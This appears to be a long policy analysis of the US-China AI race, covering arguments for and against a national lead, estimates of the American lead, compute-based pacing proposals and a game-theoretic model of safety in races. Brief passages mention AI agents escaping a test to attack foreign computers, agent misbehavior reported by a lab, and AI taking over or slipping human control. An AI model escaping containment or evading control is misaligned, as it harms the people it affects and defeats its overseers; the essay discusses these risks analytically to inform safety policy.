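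Deogin relies on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to make the great powers treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. Some succeeded, such as the effort to protect the ozone layer. Others failed when governments put national rivalry first.

The same attitude affects who gets hired and promoted. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to put AI into a range of its systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under that policy, an officer who asks for three more months of testing is arguing against the Defense Secretary. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race gives AI companies a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

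Stephen Clare, who commented on Deogin's post, objected that it treats the problem as a choice between two stories, while Aschenbrenner's argument is about incentives. If the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, governments will race to build it however essayists describe the situation. This is a fair criticism of Deogin, but it doesn't help Aschenbrenner much, because incentives that strong would also make it hard to slow down later.

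### Doubts about the lead

A country can measure its own progress much better than its rival's. Deogin thinks security officials tend to see a close race where there isn't one, as American officials did with Soviet missiles during the Cold War. A country can also be ahead in some ways and behind in others. Bauschard points out that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Officials who want to move faster can cite whichever measure makes their country's position look worst.

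The American debate in 2026 fits this only partly. Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States, but Trump shows no such doubt. On September 26 he told reporters that people who wanted to slow AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

### The last few months

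Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if AI capability jumped suddenly. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or step in before the leader got too far ahead. But people are also most likely to lose control of AI during a sudden jump, because methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on much stronger ones and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

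A delay would therefore do the most for safety just when a government thought it had the most to lose from one. A country that believes superintelligence is ten years away can delay by three months without much worry. If it believes superintelligence is three months away, the same delay might let its rival get there first. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader stopping at about this point.

Arbel and Tokson think the prize is much smaller than this, and that AI has no finish line because knowledge spreads too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But other developers learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by conquering its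 rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which require factories and skills that are hard to copy. They also consider whether recursive self-improvement could make a lead in AI last, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder this. They wrote this in May 2026, before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate makes a large gain from automated research harder to dismiss, but doesn't show how long the gain will last.

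If Arbel and Tokson are right, the leading country would lose less by slowing down than its officials fear. Its lead would also be less useful, since a country whose lead disappears in four months can't delay for six months and stay ahead.

### What the rival might do

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what China would do if it saw the United States getting close to superintelligence.

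China relies on its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons to deter attack. If American superintelligence could take that ability away, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could try to keep pace by stealing the research. If American security prevented that, they might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and gamble that the United States would not respond with all-out war. Better security could make such an attack more likely, especially if it concentrated the work at a few sites that were easy to target.

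Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only in the first three situations in this table.

| Situation | Problem for the American plan |
|---|---|
| China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do | The United States has no rival to race against |
| The United States is far ahead and hides it | A project this large is very hard to hide |
| China thinks it has a good chance of winning | The race is too close to leave time for safety work |
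| China can see that the United States is far ahead | China has a reason to steal, sabotage or attack |

The last row is the wide lead that Aschenbrenner wants. He expects sabotage attempts too, but still counts the lead as a safety margin. Katzke and Futerman think a lead wide enough to provide that margin would also provoke the attack.

Some advocates of an agreement cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. Players risk nothing by starting a war in a game, so this is weak evidence about real governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more specifically that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from trying to dominate through AI.

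China's known responses have been much milder. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Katzke and Futerman would expect a rival to copy as long as copying lets it keep up. These campaigns don't show what China would do if copying stopped working, which is the aim of American measures against distillation and theft.

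An attack also makes sense only if Chinese leaders think their nuclear weapons are about to become useless. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could make them useless, because many of the weapons are not connected to networks. But for this to prevent an attack, Chinese leaders would have to be confident that it is true, and Aschenbrenner has publicly argued the opposite.

### A trust dilemma

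Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so, and would race only if it expected the other to race. People often describe an arms race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off.

They illustrate this with made-up scores, shown below with the American score first. Their table gives the score of 2 to a country that holds back alone, which contradicts their explanation, so the version below gives it to the country that races alone.

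| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States puts the chance that China will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

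The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. That low value reflects the view that a country that won the race would still face a high risk of war, of losing control of its system, and of the few people who ran the system taking over its government. A more optimistic government might give winning alone an 8, and would then hold back only if it thought the chance that China would also hold back was above one in three. If it gave winning alone more than 10, it would race whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A long lead probably raises this value, because the leading country can expect to win with more time to spare. The country that is furthest ahead may therefore have the least interest in an agreement, even though it has the most room to slow down.

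Another of their examples shows how inspections could help. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would give them a reason to stop.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. An agreement that each country wants for its own sake needs less enforcement. Katzke and Futerman even say that fear of what would follow a violation may be enough.

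### Could either side check?

Arms control often fails because inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, accept that this rules out a treaty covering all of AI, since armies and businesses use the same systems. They think a ban on superintelligence projects alone would be easier to check. Satellites could spot huge new data centers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could provide further evidence.

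Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from civilian AI, which seemed more plausible in 2024 than it does now. Labs now use AI agents for much of their own research, and the chips that run those agents can also serve ordinary customers, so such a project is harder to tell apart from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman did warn that checking compliance with an agreement would become harder if better algorithms reduced the compute required.

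Aschenbrenner fears that in a "tight" race, one side would secretly break out of a treaty. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a wide lead is unstable too, because it tempts the follower to attack. They also think a superintelligence project would be almost impossible to hide, so a country that broke out would probably get caught.

Both dangers are real, but they depend on different kinds of information. China could decide to attack after seeing a few enormous data centers and some alarming test results. To trust a treaty, it would need to know that nobody was using existing data centers for forbidden research, which is much harder to check. Aschenbrenner therefore has good reason to doubt that a treaty could be verified today, but this doesn't make a wide lead safe.

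The two sides also disagree about when to negotiate. Aschenbrenner would wait until America was clearly going to win. Deogin thinks a deal is easier while nobody has superintelligence and neither side can be sure of getting it first, because both would then be giving up only a chance of winning. Deogin also argued that a pause would sacrifice little, because AGI might be too expensive for anyone to build without a huge government project. Private investors have since been willing to fund much more of the work than Deogin assumed.

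### How a slowdown looks from China

The responses to Amodei's September 2026 essay show how hard it would be to build trust. Chinese state media took his proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, contrasted the essay with American labs' actions. Anthropic's plans for a share offering had become public the day before, and it had recently agreed to buy vast computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years.

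The newspaper interviewed several Chinese researchers. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford more testing and audits but newer and smaller ones would struggle to, so the rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. Liang Huaixin, who studies national security at the University of International Business and Economics, saw the proposals as a way to preserve the American advantage and clear obstacles to global expansion.

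A state newspaper chose these researchers and published only what it wanted from them, so their agreement is weak evidence of the range of opinion among Chinese experts. The government's response was more general. Asked about Amodei's warning of the dangers of a Chinese lead, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good AI governance.

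Amodei's motives may be better than Global Times suggests. A lab that buys more chips could also still slow down, since it needs them for safety research and for its customers. But even a Chinese official who believed everything Amodei wrote about safety would see that he openly wants China to stay behind, and Salib expects China to refuse those terms.

American officials have similar reasons to be wary of China's calls for cooperation. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so it can call for restraint while giving up little.

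### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

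A hotline could help if, for example, an American lab's agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers. The United States could explain what had happened before China took it for a deliberate attack, which would reduce one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. But a hotline doesn't limit anyone's research or let either country inspect the other's data centers, so it gives neither a reason to believe that the other is slowing down.

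Trump ruled out much further cooperation with China on AI as soon as the summit ended. On September 26, the day both governments published statements on the results, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

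These remarks are a problem for both Aschenbrenner and his critics. Aschenbrenner expects a long lead to let the United States offer China a deal from a position of strength, but Trump cited the lead as his reason for not wanting a deal. The critics have to persuade a president who thinks he is winning to settle for an agreement. A different president, however, might use the same lead to negotiate.

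Officials kept talking, and in October they discussed making cooperation on AI an outcome of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

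The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

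The agreement on military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, and both countries can accept it without weakening their positions. An agreement to pace research would require the United States to slow down, and China to accept either permanent second place or inspections strict enough to show that the Americans had slowed down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

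## How large the American lead is and how much slowing it allows

Most estimates from 2026 put the best American models four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, and a six-month stop could use up all of it. The American lead in compute is much larger, and some researchers think it would let the United States slow down considerably without losing ground.

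### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one capability score for each model. It measures the gap on any given day as the time since the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model so far. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

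On this measure, the gap grows by a month every month until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops, so an estimate made the week after a big Chinese release will be much smaller than one made the week before.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, runs its own tests of American and Chinese models in five domains. It scores the models on a single scale, where a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

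Other estimates from the same period are lower. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch, 2026) found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three in an October 2025 estimate. This is a rough guide to the national gap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

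Anthropic wrote in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In April, Kyle Chan told a House committee that the American lead was several months or more.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a very different impression, stating that the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts the difference at 2.7%. But a difference in scores doesn't translate directly into time. Two models can score within a few percent of each other on tests that are fairly easy for both, even if the weaker one's developer needs many months to catch up.

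The gap in months can also shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about nine points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index, or about eight months. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in 2026 still corresponded to about eight points. The frontier was probably moving faster in 2026. Another Epoch AI analysis found that it had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months.

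### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the next day the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

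Benchmarks gave some support for this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its general index. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that Opus 4.8 had come out only 49 days before Kimi K3. A simple comparison of release dates would therefore put China seven weeks behind.

Kimi K3's results varied widely by task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it was good at building the visible parts of websites but weak in advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking.

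| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Website coding, rated by users | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work with large sets of files | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark | 39% | close to 90% |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

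The hacking and mathematics results matter more for a decision to slow down than the website ratings do. Amodei worries about AI agents that could take over computer networks, and Aschenbrenner about AI that can do research. A country behind in website design but well ahead in those abilities would still have a useful lead.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the model was at least four months behind the leading American models overall, and most likely about six. He thought that Moonshot had partly distilled it from American models, and that it probably did better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. He also noted that each month of lag now covers more progress than it used to. One measure of progress is the length of the software tasks that models can finish, which scaling01 reports is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model four to six months behind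 can finish tasks about a third to half as long as those the leading models can.

By November the estimates had risen again. In *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang (2026) put the American lead at six to nine months. After new American restrictions on chips and distillation, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese labs could end up as much as nine months behind.

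### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro compared publicly released models, but a lab can use a model for its own research before releasing it. For instance, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. If American labs hold their models back three months longer than Chinese labs, a public gap of six months means a real gap of nine months.

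Estimates could also overstate the American lead. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private. If so, outsiders would have trouble measuring either side's position, and an American government could pause for six months and then discover that the country's lead had been only three months at the start.

The gap also reflects distillation, because it measures how long Chinese labs take to match an American model when they can learn from its answers. Without that help, they might take much longer. Shortly before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic warned that distillation was letting Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

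### The gap in compute

In October 2026, Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought estimated that the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China. Wang puts the ratio at about seven. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December study of American chip policy, projects a ratio of about six in 2027 unless the government enforces its export controls more strictly.

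China will find it hard to close this gap with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese labs also have less to spend. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

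Even so, China has stayed within a year of the American frontier for most of the time since 2023. Either compute matters less than its advocates think, or China gets much of its progress in other ways.

### Forethought's case for pacing

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks whether it would put the United States at a disadvantage. He concludes that it probably would not, because the American lead in compute is years long while the lead in research is only a few months. Labs might, for example, work under a cap on research compute while still selling their models to customers.

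The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but several American companies share it, so Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. The extra chips let the American lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. He roughly estimates that its research would be 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments can't start until others finish.

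METR's figure for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it compares the company with its own past, not with a Chinese lab.

If he is right, an American lab could match a Chinese lab's research with 29% of its research compute (1 divided by 3.5) and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could use twice as much research compute as its rival, continue to extend its lead, and still have more than 40% of its own left over.

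Parrack also thinks pacing might lose less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks or months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. This is plausible, but one lab's setbacks aren't enough to estimate how much time the whole industry would save.

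He argues that even if faster research fails and the two countries' models end up equal, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies as China. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as 1). American companies and the military could then use several AI systems for defense for every one that China used to attack.

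This fallback depends on the models being about equal. If China's models became much better than America's, having more copies might not help enough, just as Iraq's large army didn't save it in the Gulf War.

### How much slowing the lead allows

In the earlier formula for a lead, the leader's speed depends on *v*, the full speed of American research relative to Chinese research, and *f*, the fraction of that full speed at which American labs choose to work. If Chinese labs keep to their normal pace, the American lead changes by *T*(*fv* − 1) months over *T* months.

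At Parrack's figure of 1.9, the lead stays the same when *f* is 0.53, because 0.53 times 1.9 is about 1. The table shows what would happen over six months at this and other speeds. The compute column extends his conversion to smaller amounts of compute, assuming that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

| American research speed | Research compute used | Change in lead if *v* is 1.9 | Change in lead if *v* is 1 |
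|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | +5.4 months | 0 |
| Three-quarters speed | 57% | +2.6 months | −1.5 months |
| 53% of full speed | 29% | 0 | −2.8 months |
| Quarter speed | 7% | −3.2 months | −4.5 months |
| Complete stop | 0% | −6 months | −6 months |

If a country can do research faster than its rivals, it loses much less of its lead by slowing down, but that speed doesn't help during a complete stop because its labs are doing no research. With the leads people have estimated for 2026, a six-month stop would leave the United States between two months behind and three months ahead.

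Once work resumed at 1.9 times China's speed, American labs would gain 0.9 months on their rivals every month and recover the six months in a little under seven. That is reassuring if falling behind would at worst lose them some customers, but much less reassuring if China could use a brief lead to start its own intelligence explosion, since it might then speed up too much for the United States to catch it.

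Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research to 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027, with outside auditors checking compliance. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over unless governments use the time to set up something more lasting.

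In their example of how a lab might divide its compute, capability research gets 64%, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters. By the table's conversion, research would run at a little under half speed. Over a year, the lead would shrink by about one month if *v* is 1.9 and by more than six months if *v* is 1. The United States could accept a one-month loss even with its present lead, but a loss of more than six months could use up nearly all of it.

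### How the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. A government that can order its companies to work together could give one project most of the country's chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a fivefold compute advantage had produced a lead of only three to six months partly because American compute was divided among competing companies.

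With a national ratio of nine to one, a single American lab would need a ninth of the country's AI compute, or about 11%, to match everything China has. A lab with 20% would have 1.8 times as much as a fully pooled China and could do research about 1.35 times as fast. It could still slow down a little, but it would need 56% of its research compute to keep its lead instead of 29%. Pooling chips for research would also leave Chinese companies with fewer to serve their customers.

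Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. In Rhodium Group's more permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, and the ratio falls from seven to one in 2027 to between three and five to one by 2030. In its strict scenario, the American government cracks down on smuggling and rentals and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the ratio reaches 12 to one in 2027. By 2030 it could be as high as 17 to one or as low as five to one, depending mostly on how many chips China can make.

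The next table shows what some of these ratios would mean for pacing, assuming the gap between leading labs changes in proportion to the national gap.

| National compute ratio | Ratio between leading labs | American research speed | Research compute needed to keep the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 times China's | 86% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.4 times | 51% |
| 7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.7 times | 37% |
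| 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 times | 29% |
| 12 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 | 2.2 times | 21% |

With a compute advantage of three to one, the United States would have almost no room to slow down without losing its lead. Anyone who wants to use that advantage for safety therefore has a strong reason to care about chip exports. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between its two scenarios.

Parrack also asks what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident, which it could do by relying on a wrong estimate of its own speed. Suppose American labs ran at 53% of full speed for a year because they thought *v* was 1.9, but it was 1.4. They would lose about three months of their lead, and might not notice if Chinese labs were keeping their best models private. A government could guard against this by starting with a milder slowdown and checking the gap every few months. But it would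 still need measurements accurate to within a month or two, and the estimates for 2026 vary by more than that.

### Whether the gap has widened

If American labs were doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, and nothing helped China catch up, the American lead would grow by 0.9 months every month. A lead of six to ten months at the start of 2025 would have reached 22 to 26 months by July 2026. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap for open models had shrunk to between four and seven months, and even the largest estimates of the gap for Kimi K3 were far below two years.

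This test isn't completely fair, because Parrack thinks that compute speeds up research more as AI becomes better at doing research, and AI did much less of it in early 2025. His figure might therefore describe the end of 2026 better than the previous two years. If the gap was six months when Kimi K3 came out, growth of 0.9 months per month would have widened it to between nine and ten months by late November, close to the upper estimates for that month. But those estimates came from different people using different methods, and *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) links the increase to nine months with the new restrictions on China, not with faster American research.

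If Parrack's figure was right throughout and the gap stayed level, Chinese labs' own research would account for only about 53% of their progress.

Some of China's unexplained progress may come from chips that the estimates miss. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Rhodium's strict scenario would double the compute ratio in 2027, which implies that smuggling, rentals and H200 sales would otherwise provide about half of China's compute. By the same conversion, losing that half would slow Chinese research by about 30%. These chips can explain some of the progress only if Parrack's nine-to-one ratio leaves some of them out, in which case the true American advantage in speed is smaller than 1.9.

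Distillation probably explains some of the rest. Kimi K3's uneven results might be expected from a model that had copied some abilities better than others. Chinese labs also learn from published research and from seeing which American approaches work, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. Or compute may speed up research less than Parrack estimates. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributes, so it would be unwise to plan a long slowdown on the assumption that *v* is 1.9.

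### A follower that copies

If much of China's AI progress comes from the United States, China may also slow down when the United States does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list this as a benefit of pacing American AI development. Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distill, and any algorithms or models they stole would be less advanced.

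Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and stops for six months. If China continues at its normal pace, the lead falls to one month. If 47% of China's progress comes from copying and all the copying ends as soon as American labs stop, China advances only 3.2 months and the lead falls to 3.8 months.

The copying wouldn't end that quickly, because Chinese labs would still have seven months of American progress to learn from. If the speed of copying fell in proportion to what was left to copy, the lead would shrink to about two months. The United States would do better if its labs stopped both training and releasing new models, since every release gives Chinese labs something new to distill. But the labs would then lose sales. A plan like Parrack's, which keeps deployment going, would instead have to rely on detecting and blocking distillation.

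Theft is harder to include in this calculation. Distillation reduces a lead gradually, but a spy who copied a model's weights could eliminate most of it in a day, including any part that came from unreleased models. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks China has a clear path to competing unless American labs drastically improve their security. Parrack, citing a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, thinks the labs are not on track to protect themselves from a foreign government and would probably need help to do so.

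He argues that pacing would give them time to do this, and that the United States can't rely on its lead until they have. But labs can start security work before any slowdown, and stopping research doesn't make a lab's existing models harder to steal. A government that planned to use the lead for safety would do better to pay for stronger security first, while American labs are still working at full speed.

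## How competition between American labs limits a national lead

Several competing companies share the American lead over China, so a lab that slows down alone can fall behind its American rivals. A lab deciding how careful to be therefore has to consider its closest competitor, which is usually another American company.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

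A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's closest rival trails it by *D*. The rival can win only by setting its safety slightly below *s* − *D*, which would give it about that chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader pays only if

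*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety at *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, its rival will cut corners and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3, because the rival will take bigger risks to avoid losing.

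Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some upper limit. With a limit of 1, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), so extra teams make the race closer. The table applies their formulas.

| Number of teams | Average gap between the top two | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
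|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% (2/3) | 42% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% (4/5) | 61% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% (5/6) | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. They assume shortcuts matter so much that the weakest possible team could tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest took all of them. The risk is lower if skill counts for more, but adding another team always makes the race more dangerous as long as the teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest persuading teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries.

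### Two American labs and a Chinese one

Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity. In a small extension of their model where enmity varies between pairs, the leader has a separate limit of *D*/*e* for each rival and must stay within the lowest one.

A hypothetical American lab is 0.1 ahead of another American lab and 0.6 ahead of a Chinese one. The American rival would dislike losing (*e* = 0.5), while the Chinese lab would consider an American victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1).

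| Situation | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American labs compete | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| They compete, and the lead over China doubles | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The American labs merge | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| They compete, but their enmity falls to one-sixth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The leading American lab has enough of a margin over China to choose a safety level of 0.6, but it chooses 0.2 because of its American rival. Doubling the national lead doesn't raise that level. If the real industry is like this, stricter export controls and better defenses against distillation won't make American labs more careful until something else eases the competition between them.

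Merging the American labs would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 40%. A large enough fall in enmity would reduce it by as much without a merger, which is one reason to take cooperation between the labs seriously.

### When speed is valuable in itself

In the 2013 model, a team gains nothing from speed except a better chance of winning, so a leader that is far enough ahead has no other use for its margin and becomes completely safe. Aschenbrenner hopes a leading country will do the same, but the model's result depends on the assumption that there is no other reason to hurry. In practice, a lab that moves faster also earns revenue sooner, and a government gets new weapons sooner.

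If speed has a value *b*, a successful AI is worth 1 + *b*(1 − *s*) to the team that builds it, where *s* is both the team's level of safety and its chance of success. A team that takes fewer precautions therefore gains more from a success but is less likely to have one, and its expected payoff is *s* + *bs*(1 − *s*). A leader with no close rival still chooses complete safety (*s* = 1) if *b* is 1 or less. If *b* is greater than 1, its best choice of *s* falls to (1 + *b*)/(2*b*).

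At *b* = 2, the leader chooses a safety level of at most 0.75, however far ahead it is, and so accepts at least a 25% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, its safety level rises with its lead until the lead reaches 0.75, and any further lead goes entirely to speed. At *b* = 4, the maximum safety level is about 0.63. The maximum never falls below 0.5 in this version, but only because the formula makes speed worthless after a disaster.

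Valuing speed also makes a close race less safe. If both American labs in the earlier example had a *b* of 2, the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to about 0.12, because the rival would have more to gain from undercutting it.

Nobody knows what *b* is for a real lab. A value of 1, which may sound extreme, means that dropping every precaution would double what a success is worth. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade could put a high value on speed for unselfish reasons.

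### What rivals know, and how far behind they are

In the 2013 model, learning about each other's capabilities usually makes the teams less careful. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

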